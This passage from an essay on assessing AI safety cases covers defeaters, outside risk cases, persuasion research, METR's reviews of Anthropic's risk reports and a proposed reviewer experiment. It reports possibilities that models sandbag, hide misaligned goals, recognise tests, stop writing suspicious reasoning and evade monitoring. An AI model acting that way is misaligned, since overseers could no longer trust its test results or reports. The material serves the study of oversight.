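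The residual doubt is more troubling. Barrett and colleagues assumed, for the sake of the exercise, that it was minor because monitoring would still catch the attacks, only later. But the subclaim is about catching them within a day, so catching them later would make it false. To justify calling the risk small, the developer would also have to estimate how much damage a new kind of attack could do before anyone noticed, and nobody knows what the attack would be. Barrett and colleagues call this a conundrum and suspect it will affect frontier AI safety cases generally.

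It also exposes a weakness in the rules. The top claim is unsupported while the doubt is open. Once the developer labels the doubt a residual risk, the software ignores it and the claim can become supported again, even though nobody has learned anything new about the monitoring. A reviewer short of time should probably start with the residual doubts and the reasons given for accepting them.

### Does an answer restore confidence or raise it?

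Engineers disagree about how much credit an answered doubt deserves. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, by Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), the author of a safety case who refutes a defeater gets back to where they started. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and has it increase with every doubt removed. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open, but they show what the second view would mean for the seven-day claim, using invented figures:

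| Defeater answered | Confidence if answering only restores it | Confidence if answering raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither raised yet | 17% | 17% |
| Managers may not shut the model down | 17% | 20% |
| Monitoring may be too slow | 17% | 25% |

The claim is far from convincing under either view in this example, but a full safety case might have dozens of answered doubts, and then the choice between the views would matter a lot.

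Each view seems right in some cases. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure of a claim, and an investigation would find a fault in half of all false claims and in no true ones. If the investigation finds nothing, she should become 89% sure (80 / (80 + 10)), because the claim has passed a test it could have failed. If instead she had never thought of the doubt, her 80% was too high. Hearing about the doubt should lower her confidence, and a good answer may only return it to 80%.

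The third possibility, and the worrying one, is that the developer investigated 20 independent doubts of this kind and wrote up one that came out well. Almost any false claim would survive at least one of 20 such investigations, so the reviewer has learned practically nothing and her confidence should stay at 80%. An answered doubt should raise her confidence only if the developer would also have reported a bad answer.

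### Answered doubts can persuade too well

The developer chooses which doubts to record and how strongly to word them. It has an incentive to choose doubts it can answer, and research on persuasion suggests that doing so would make the safety case more convincing.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and people found them more credible. Messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same order of persuasiveness in an experiment with 17 messages.

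If reviewers react in the same way, a developer gains by including doubts it has answered but loses by including those it hasn't. It would therefore have an incentive to leave out the unanswered doubts, which are the most useful ones to a reviewer. A safety case full of refuted objections could then be more misleading than a plainly one-sided one, because it looks as if somebody has already done the reviewer's job.

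The effect is probably small, though. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether to mention the other side. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, roughly the difference between persuading 45% and 55% of an audience. A choice that was more persuasive on average was also not reliably more persuasive in a new study. The studies tested persuasive messages, not technical documents that a reader may have weeks to check.

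Extra persuasion isn't necessarily bad, either. If a developer has good answers to serious objections, a reviewer should trust its case more. It would be a problem if reviewers gave bad answers nearly as much credit as good ones, but studies that measure only persuasion can't show whether they do.

### Questions for the reviewer

A regulator can also leave the safety case unchanged and ask the reviewer, before she decides, to rate the strength of the side it leaves out. This takes a minute, and in the legal disputes it cut the gap between people who had read opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

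In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer's own team do this, asking for the most likely reason their safety case failed. A reviewer could do the same with the finished document. She might imagine that, six months after her approval, the model has helped somebody shut down a power grid, and write down how it happened. Her account need not follow the developer's diagram, so she may think of a route to failure that the diagram leaves out. Like the other prompts, the exercise might only make her more pessimistic about every system, sound or flawed.

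The analysis of competing hypotheses should do better on this point, at least in theory. Richards Heuer developed it for analysts at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how well each piece fits each explanation. She ignores evidence that fits them all, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For a low score on the hacking challenges, the table might look like this:

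| Evidence | The model can't hack | The testers didn't try hard enough | The model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score on the challenges | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Score stays low after training on worked solutions | Fits | Fits less well | Fits less well |
| Independent experts find no way to raise the score | Fits | Fits badly | Fits |

The low score, which is the developer's main evidence, doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, but the other two rows do. This is the same comparison that Bloomfield and Rushby want from confirmation measures, except that here the claim is compared with specific rivals instead of its negation.

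Trials of the method have been disappointing. In an experiment reported in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts trained in it didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. One possible reason, given in *Resolving Goal Conflicts* (2015), is that the results depend heavily on what the analyst already knows. She has to think of the explanations herself and judge how well each piece of evidence fits them. In the table above, an analyst who had never heard of sandbagging would leave out the third column, and filling in the other two would still make her feel more thorough.

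### Doubts from a language model

Language models could supply some of the missing knowledge. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using them to find defeaters, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examines how well one model writes rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters. Current models are far more capable than those available in 2024.

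Once doubts have been found, somebody has to decide which ones matter. Barrett and colleagues tried to automate this step too. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a panel of 50 experts, such as economists and policy analysts. Each expert estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus.

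They then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to prove correct. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave only 19% to the eighth, which was that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from testers who retrained it to bring them out. The answers hardly changed when Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise, but they could still be inaccurate. The seven similar figures are also little help to a reviewer deciding which defeater to examine first.

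A reviewer can run such a search herself, which matters more than who is better at it. If she does, the developer no longer controls which doubts she sees or how strongly they are worded. She could compare her list with the developer's and ask about any serious doubt that appears only on hers. But a model that has read only the safety case can't find failed tests that the case leaves out, and neither can a critic without access to the test records.

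## Having a separate author argue that the system is unsafe

A developer that writes its own doubts into a safety case still decides which doubts to include. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose giving that decision to a group of outside experts. The experts would write a risk case, a document arguing that the system poses unacceptable risk, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. They cite Leveson's and Haddon-Cave's complaints about safety cases, and take the term "risk case" from Haddon-Cave, who used it for a rather different document.

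### A trial with two documents

Under the proposal, the developer and the outside experts would respond to each other several times, partly in person, and the regulator would then decide based on both documents. The proposal is modeled on the advisory committee meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Clymer and colleagues like that the committee members are outside experts, that other people can often take part, that discussions go on the public record unless they involve trade secrets, and that there is a formal vote. At these meetings, FDA staff present their own analysis of a drug after the manufacturer presents its analysis, but nobody has the job of arguing for rejection.

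Clymer and colleagues also want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. Regulators could achieve this by funding capable red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and by giving other experts a reason to contribute. They don't explain how a regulator would measure effort, and a risk team can do less with the same hours if it lacks the developer's test records. Suppose a developer spends 60 person-months on its safety case, 40 of them on building and running tests. A risk team with the full test records can spend 60 person-months looking for what the tests missed. A team without them might first need 40 person-months to reproduce the tests.

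### Challenging the case in stages

Barrett and colleagues also want outside critics, but would have them attack the developer's document instead of writing their own. The developer first assembles a team with varied backgrounds. For the cyber template, this would include specialists in cybersecurity, safety engineering and frontier AI. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions and records the weaknesses as defeaters. The team's colleagues who know the subject but didn't work on the safety case then look for more. Finally, outsiders such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same, perhaps for a bounty. The developer revises the safety case after each stage and lists whatever it can't fix as residual doubts.

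This probably produces a better safety case, but the reviewer still gets a single document from people who want her approval. She sees the critics' objections only in the developer's wording, next to the developer's answers. A risk case would let her read the critics directly and judge whether the developer had answered them. A regulator could ask for both, with the staged challenge first.

### Do opposite biases cancel?

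Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased when they argue for safety, because they want a particular answer. They think this is tolerable because challengers want the opposite answer, so the two sets of biases "cancel each other out", or at least largely correct each other. They compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer can be partial because the prosecutor is too.

Whether this works depends on how large the biases are and where they come from. Imagine a scale of danger from 0 to 100, a system whose true position is 50, and a reviewer who settles halfway between the developer and the critic:

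| Situation | Developer's estimate | Critic's estimate | Reviewer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is 20 points too low and the critic 20 too high | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| The critic can make a case for only 5 points too high | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |
| The biases are equal, but both sides trust a test that hides 15 points of danger | 15 | 55 | 35 |
| The critic is weak and both sides trust the test | 15 | 40 | 27.5 |

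A critic with less skill, money or access than the developer corrects only part of the developer's bias. Even an equally matched critic won't correct errors that both sides share. For example, both might wrongly believe that capture-the-flag challenges resemble real attacks. Shared errors seem likely in frontier AI because developers and outside evaluators often use similar tests and read the same research.

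Even if the critic's arguments exactly cancelled the bias from the safety case, they would correct only the reviewer's average judgment across systems. To help her tell flawed systems from sound ones, the critic has to object more strongly to the flawed ones, which requires knowing the particular system.

Barrett and colleagues' main practical example is the missile-defence assessment that found ways an interceptor could launch by accident. Someone involved said this was partly because the assessors had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. That supports using neutral assessors, but it isn't evidence that assessors with a bias towards finding the system unsafe would do as well.

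### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

The closest thing to a risk case in practice is a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a fixed standard. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

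Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the passages Anthropic planned to redact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR saw the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including some about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop writing it down, which would make the chain of thought a poor guide to what the model is doing.

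Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is good evidence that an outsider can uncover something the developer missed. But METR did this by asking a question, and might have done it just as well without arguing for either side.

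An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had dealt with the others. METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that the model might do some misaligned reasoning without writing it out, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. The internal team also accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, but thought more time might have resolved some of the disputes.

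METR was more critical in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates this claim "Uncertain", partly because the model could probably recognise that the test scenarios were artificial. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

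METR's next review dealt with Anthropic's claim that the same model was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Five had initially given less reassuring answers, and when Anthropic followed up with them, one never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was a chance of under 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

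METR had already called the survey weak in its previous review, but for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) it had the questions and could explain why. METR assessed the quality of the argument separately from the safety of the system. It judged the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

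In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Opposing cases or neutral audits?

METR's reviews are audits. METR rated the evidence and reasoning for each of Anthropic's claims, and its own agreement with the claim. The internal review was similar, although Anthropic employees wrote it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes the internal review as a fact check with some independent analysis, and "basically" a critique.

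An opposing case would have combined METR's objections differently. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR made these points, among others:

- The model's training had changed enough that its predecessor's good behaviour was not strong reassurance.
- The model could probably recognise tests.
- It had misbehaved in minor ways that the main assessment had not caught.
- Its predecessor might sometimes be able to evade monitoring when it worked without written reasoning.

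A risk case could have combined these points into a single argument that the model may have dangerous aims, that the tests may have missed them, and that the monitoring may miss what the model does next. METR rated each point separately as minor or significant, and none as critical. Those ratings may well have been right, but a reader who wants the best argument against Anthropic has to put it together herself.

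METR's first Frontier Risk Report comes closer to a risk case, because METR built the argument itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see confidential evidence about the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside a company. METR arranged its findings under means, motive and opportunity, as a prosecutor might, but it didn't have to argue that the systems were unsafe.

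Anthropic's August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model can review an assessment quickly and cheaply, but this one is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, so Claude is hardly a disinterested outsider.

METR accepted Anthropic's verdict of low risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. This could be because the risk really was low, or because auditors who start from the developer's argument tend to reach similar conclusions. A risk case written by people who had not yet read the developer's report would help distinguish these explanations.

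### Access and independence

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 took place under an unpaid agreement, according to METR (2026), and METR had no financial relationship with the company during the pilot either. This removes one reason to please Anthropic, but METR still depends on it for access. What METR saw, and how far Anthropic controlled what it published, varied a lot:

| Review | What the reviewers had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
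|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, on sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one staff interview | Review before publication; it made no changes |
| METR, March 2026, on sabotage | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto or redaction; METR reworded one minor issue |
| METR, May 2026, on automated research | Confidential supplement, survey questions | Veto or redaction; it made no redactions |
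| Jurkovic and colleagues at METR, October 2026, on misalignment | Internal report only | Veto or redaction; it made no redactions |
| METR, November 2026, on automated research | Private version of the report, extensive other internal data | Redaction of confidential information; METR could disclose that this had happened |
| METR, November 2026, on Mythos 5.2 | Access to the model, some company information | Review and editing; METR approved the final text |

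Anthropic seems to have used these rights sparingly, but critics who know that the developer can block publication may still soften their wording. This would matter more for a risk case than for a review, since a risk case's author is supposed to reach a conclusion that the developer dislikes.

The choice of reviewer matters too. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Before METR's reviews of two sections of the August report appeared, Constantin noted that the Trust had not requested an outside review of that report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 of the company's policy requires outside review if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The company therefore has a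 say in whether the requirement applies.

Reviewers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

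OpenAI didn't give specifics, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, other employees may now say less to evaluators. To protect both candid employees and genuine secrets, the developer and the reviewers could agree in writing before a review what staff may discuss, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement.

The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the US bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be well placed to uncover what only the company knows. But their role would be closer to an investigating judge's than an opposing lawyer's. They wouldn't have the job of arguing against the developer, and after months in its offices they might come to share its assumptions. A regulator could have the evaluators collect the facts and pass them to a separate author, who would write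 the risk case.

### A one-page risk case

For the cyber template, the summary of a risk case about an imaginary model might look like this:

- **Top claim:** Deploying the system poses unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Route to harm:** A technically minded non-expert uses the model to shut down a regional water supply.
- **Ability:** The developer reports that the model solved 4 of 20 capture-the-flag challenges, below the apprentice's score of 8. With more attempts and better supporting software, it solved 11.
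- **Realistic trial:** With the model's help, three of five volunteers broke into a replica of a water company's network. None of another five managed it without the model.
- **Safeguards:** The model's filters delayed the successful volunteers by less than an hour.
- **Severity:** A week without water would endanger hospital patients across the region.
- **Concessions:** The authors found no sign of sandbagging or of new kinds of attack.
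- **What would change the authors' minds:** A trial with 60 volunteers in which the model makes no difference.
- **The authors' own estimate:** A 30% chance of such an attack within a year.

Unlike the defeaters in the original template, the higher score and the trial are direct evidence that the model is dangerous. The developer can still answer them, for example by pointing out that if three of the ten volunteers would have succeeded with or without the model, there was a 1 in 12 chance that all three would be assigned to the group that had it.

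Doubts about individual steps also compound in a risk case. If a reviewer is 80% sure of each of the four steps from ability to severity, and the steps are independent, she should be only 41% sure of the whole route. However, a risk case has to establish only one such route.

### How to present the pair

A regulator could use the following procedure:

1. The developer registers its tests before running them and gives the risk authors every result.
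2. Both sides sign a list of agreed facts, such as the model's scores and the number of tests.
3. Each side writes a main document of no more than 20 pages, with the same headings and with the evidence in an annex.
4. Each side replies to the other once.
5. They jointly list the cruxes, which are the disagreements that would change the decision if somebody settled them, and say what evidence would settle each one.
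6. Half of the reviewers read the safety case first and the other half read the risk case first. All of them write down how likely they think it is that the system is safe, after the first document and again at the end.

The page limit stops the developer from persuading reviewers by writing more, but two documents of the same length can make the two sides' cases look equally strong when they aren't. The risk authors should therefore be allowed to submit two pages and say that they found little. In the imaginary example, the cruxes might be whether the replica network was realistic and whether the trial's result would hold up with more volunteers. METR made a similar suggestion in 2025, that Anthropic state which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

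Clymer and colleagues want several rounds of replies. One round is probably enough to begin with, because further rounds added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges. At least one reviewer should examine the test data before reading either document, so that someone checks the evidence rather than only comparing the two sides.

Having some reviewers read the safety case first and others read the opposing case first prevents the reading order from always favouring the developer, though the first document can still influence how a reviewer reads the second. If the two groups reach very different conclusions, the regulator also learns that the order affected their judgements and can ask them to discuss the points behind their disagreement together before voting.

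### Cost, delay and secrecy

Matching a developer's effort would be expensive. A regulator could save money by commissioning full risk cases only for models close to a danger threshold and for a random sample of the rest.

Delay may be the harder problem. METR's pilot review took nearly ten weeks. Its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took about three weeks, but the model was already in public use. When METR published its review of the February report in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Risk authors would need to start when the developer starts on its safety case, and update their work as the model changes.

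Companies also have legitimate secrets. Anthropic made five redactions in the public version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR read the redacted passages and thought that publishing them would do the company some harm and tell the public little, although METR would have released part of one. The same approach could work for a risk case. Reviewers would read everything, each gap would be marked in the public version, and the risk authors would state whether their conclusions depended on the missing material.

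Some details, such as how to shut down a water supply, are dangerous to publish whoever owns them, and a risk case needs more of them than a safety case does. The risk case's authors could put the method in an annex for a few security-cleared reviewers and publish only the kind of attack, the number of people who tried it and how many succeeded. But outside experts could not then check the most important part of the argument.

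### Pretend critics and weak ones

If a regulator assigns someone to argue that a system is unsafe, reviewers may dismiss the argument as play-acting. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates, who had been asked to disagree with a group, with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas. In a related experiment, devil's advocates tended to prompt people to think of more support for what they already believed. These studies are a reason to prefer sincere critics, but they don't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic.

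The regulator could look for authors who already have doubts about the system. But if it keeps looking until it finds somebody worried enough, it may choose someone with eccentric views, so it should tell reviewers how many qualified people it approached and what they thought. The authors should also state their own estimate of the risk, as in the one-page example, so that nobody has to guess how much of the argument they believe.

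Because a weak risk case can give false reassurance, reviewers need to know who wrote it, how long the authors had, what they saw and what the developer refused to show them. The regulator could also test prospective authors on old safety cases with known flaws. If a team misses most of those flaws, reviewers should not be reassured when it finds none in a new system.

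## Whether professional reviewers are affected, and how to test it

Most of the people in the experiments on one-sided arguments were students, freelancers or online volunteers. Expertise doesn't always prevent bias, since car mechanics overlooked missing branches in fault trees and doctors changed their probability estimates when a question named more diseases. But safety case reviewers have their own training and habits, and there is very little direct evidence about them. The studies of real safety cases had no control groups, and the controlled experiments tested readers on other material. None of these studies randomly assigned professional reviewers to different formats of an AI safety case.

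### Two readers, different faults

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three public safety cases. Two of them read each case separately and then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies:

| Safety case | Reviewer A found | Reviewer B found | Both found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
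| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a single system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first case, for example, four premises supported a claim that there was good evidence for the design of the flight crews' training. Three were only assertions that somebody had specified parts of the training.

The overlap in that case is small partly because Reviewer A stopped flagging a repeated error after the first few times, while Reviewer B flagged it every time. The third case is a fairer comparison. Reviewer A found ten fallacies, including half of the eight that Reviewer B found. If A finds about half of all fallacies, there were about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed about six. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The true number would be higher if some fallacies are harder to spot than others.

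So even readers looking for bad reasoning probably miss a lot of it. This doesn't show that the safety cases misled anybody. Two of the three were preliminary, and the readers judged only the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. The one-sidedness of safety cases affected the list of fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues drew up for reviewers to check. They left out fallacies that occur in refutations, because safety cases seldom contain refutations. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to test whether the list helps reviewers.

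### Safety cases that satisfied auditors

BlackBerry QNX provides better evidence about safety cases that did pass review. Outside auditors had accepted all of the company's safety cases before it switched in 2018 to eliminative argumentation, the method of listing doubts and ruling them out. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the new method uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. The company could fix some immediately but had to send its certification body 13 requests for more time.

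One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on every change to the code. In earlier years the people preparing the safety case had asked whether programmers published the results, and heard that they did. In 2018 they asked whether anyone could think of an exception. Some programmers said that colleagues didn't always publish new results after revising a change, and that this had bothered them for some time. Hobbs writes that auditors could have found this problem and the others he describes without the new method, but hadn't.

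This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that one-sided safety cases get past professional reviewers. But there was no comparison group, and a fresh search by any method might have found something new. Some of the problems were trivial, so the auditors may have been right to certify the product. The programmers who were asked the useful question also knew something that no reader could have worked out from the finished document, though an auditor who interviews staff could ask the same question.

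Hobbs tested experimentally whether the notation used for a safety case influences the structure of its argument (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). He later cited the paper as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, though his concern is with the people who write safety cases rather than those who review them.

### How practitioners become confident

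Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, defeaters (reasons an argument might be wrong) and checklists. They were wary of methods that calculate confidence as a number, and complained that methods for assessing confidence meant extra work and came with too little guidance. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks. They described what makes them confident, which may differ from what should make them confident.

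Their wariness about numbers seems justified. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 techniques and found an empirical assessment of only two. The inventors had typically shown their technique giving a plausible answer in one example. For nine of the 12, Graydon and Holloway constructed an example in which the technique gave an untrustworthy answer. They argue that examples can't establish that a technique does better than the alternatives, and that doing so would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Defeaters and risk cases would need the same kind of evidence.

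### Training and accountability

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent experiment on professionals. The participants were 71 risk analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, and 118 master's students. They answered questions about how they would test a hypothesis, took about 40 minutes of training, and then answered similar questions. The training consisted of a lecture on biases and a group exercise modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

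The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions unrelated to risk, but they still showed some. Training reduced the bias by a similar amount in both groups but did not remove it. The training effect was medium-sized by the usual conventions (a partial eta squared of 0.109).

The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Everyone answered the second set of questions in the same session, so we can't tell whether the effect lasted beyond it. The questions measured whether people look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Reviewers must also allow for the fact that somebody else selected the evidence, and the training may not help with that.

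Most participants thought they were less biased than the average person, and how biased they thought they were didn't correlate with their scores. A regulator therefore can't identify its most susceptible reviewers by asking them how biased they are.

Making reviewers justify their judgements might help, depending on whom they answer to. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience. The audience must also care about accuracy and sound reasoning, and its views must be unknown to them. People tend to drift towards the audience's view if they know it, and to defend their own if they have already committed to it. An auditor who reports to a company with a launch date knows that the company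 wants a favourable assessment, and may lean towards giving one. A regulator could tell reviewers at the start that an outside panel will question some of them, chosen at random, about how they reached their decisions.

### Who knows the right answer?

To find out whether a format misleads reviewers, researchers have to know which safety cases are sound. They could ask experts, but experts on AI safety often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model. At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgements in which they were strongly confident. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least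 two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree on these 77% of the time.

Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, acknowledges that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for such tasks even though people often disagree. Haste may explain some of the disagreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

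AI reviewers would be useful if they could do this work. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that checking safety arguments by hand takes expensive expertise. But the best model Baig and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Fable 5, needed its maximum reasoning effort to match the experts' labels 60% of the time, and matched only 48% at low effort. The other models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's probability by as much as 25 points.

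These results are a reason not to let models give the final verdict on a safety case. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can find a particular error in an argument, because that is a different task from guessing which of two proposals an expert would prefer.

### A trial with planted flaws

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' verdicts by writing a sound safety case and then making a copy that is identical except for one serious flaw, so that they already know the right answer. For the cyber template, both copies might report that the model scored below the apprentice's level on the capture-the-flag challenges, with the test logs in an annex. In the flawed copy, the logs would show that the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes. The catalogue in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) would be a better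 source of flaws than the researchers' imaginations.

Chance would decide which of four formats each reviewer gets:

- the one-sided safety case;
- the safety case with defeaters and the developer's answers to them;
- the safety case and a risk case;
- the safety case and a neutral report, which contains every fact in the risk case but doesn't argue for a conclusion.

All reviewers would get the same annex and the same total reading time. The neutral report is included because a risk case adds information as well as changing the format. If reviewers do equally well with the risk case and the neutral report, the improvement came from the extra facts rather than the advocacy.

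The people who write the defeaters and the risk cases must not know whether they have the sound copy or the flawed one. Otherwise they would point out the planted flaw, and the trial would test only whether reviewers can recognize a flaw they have been shown. Each copy should have its own group of several writers, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad critic.

Each reviewer would read six safety cases, three of them flawed, and never both copies of the same one. After each, she would write down:

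1. how likely she thinks it is that the evidence supports the top claim;
2. whether she would approve the system;
3. every flaw she found.

The reviewer states her confidence before listing flaws because listing them first might change it, as writing down contrary reasons did in Koriat and colleagues' experiments. The first question is about the evidence rather than whether the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is bad, and the planted flaw determines only whether the argument is bad. Her list of flaws shows whether she refused a flawed case because of the planted flaw or an unrelated quibble.

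### Better judgement or just more refusals

A reviewer scores a hit when she refuses a flawed case, and a false alarm when she refuses a sound one. Here are some invented results:

| Format | Hits | False alarms | Right decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided case | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 |
| With defeaters | 60% | 22% | 69% | 1.03 |
| With a risk case | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 |

The last column gives d′, a standard measure of how well a reviewer tells sound cases from flawed ones. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It estimates how far apart the reviewer's impressions of sound and flawed cases are, assuming both follow bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who can't tell the cases apart has a d′ of 0, however strict she is.

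In this example, the defeaters only made reviewers stricter. Reviewers caught more flawed cases but also rejected more sound ones, and d′ stayed the same. The share of right decisions still rose from 65% to 69%, because half of the cases in the trial were flawed. If only 5% were flawed, the same change in strictness would reduce that share from about 88% to 77%. A useful format should increase hits without adding false alarms, and the risk case did this while producing as many hits as the defeaters.

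Something similar may have happened to an AI judge in *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older model, caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and rejected none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and rejected 25.6% of the sound ones. The aggressive prompt may have made the model stricter without making it better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The second result corresponds to a d′ of 0.80, and a very lenient judge with the same d′ would catch 5.4% of unsound proposals while rejecting about 0.8% of sound ones, which is close to the result with the standard prompt.

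Researchers can also use the reviewers' probabilities to measure how well reviewers tell sound cases from flawed ones, regardless of how high a probability they require before accepting a case. Researchers would pair every sound case with every flawed one and count how often the sound one got the higher probability. With the invented figures, this would be about 77% of pairs for the first two formats and 86% for the third.

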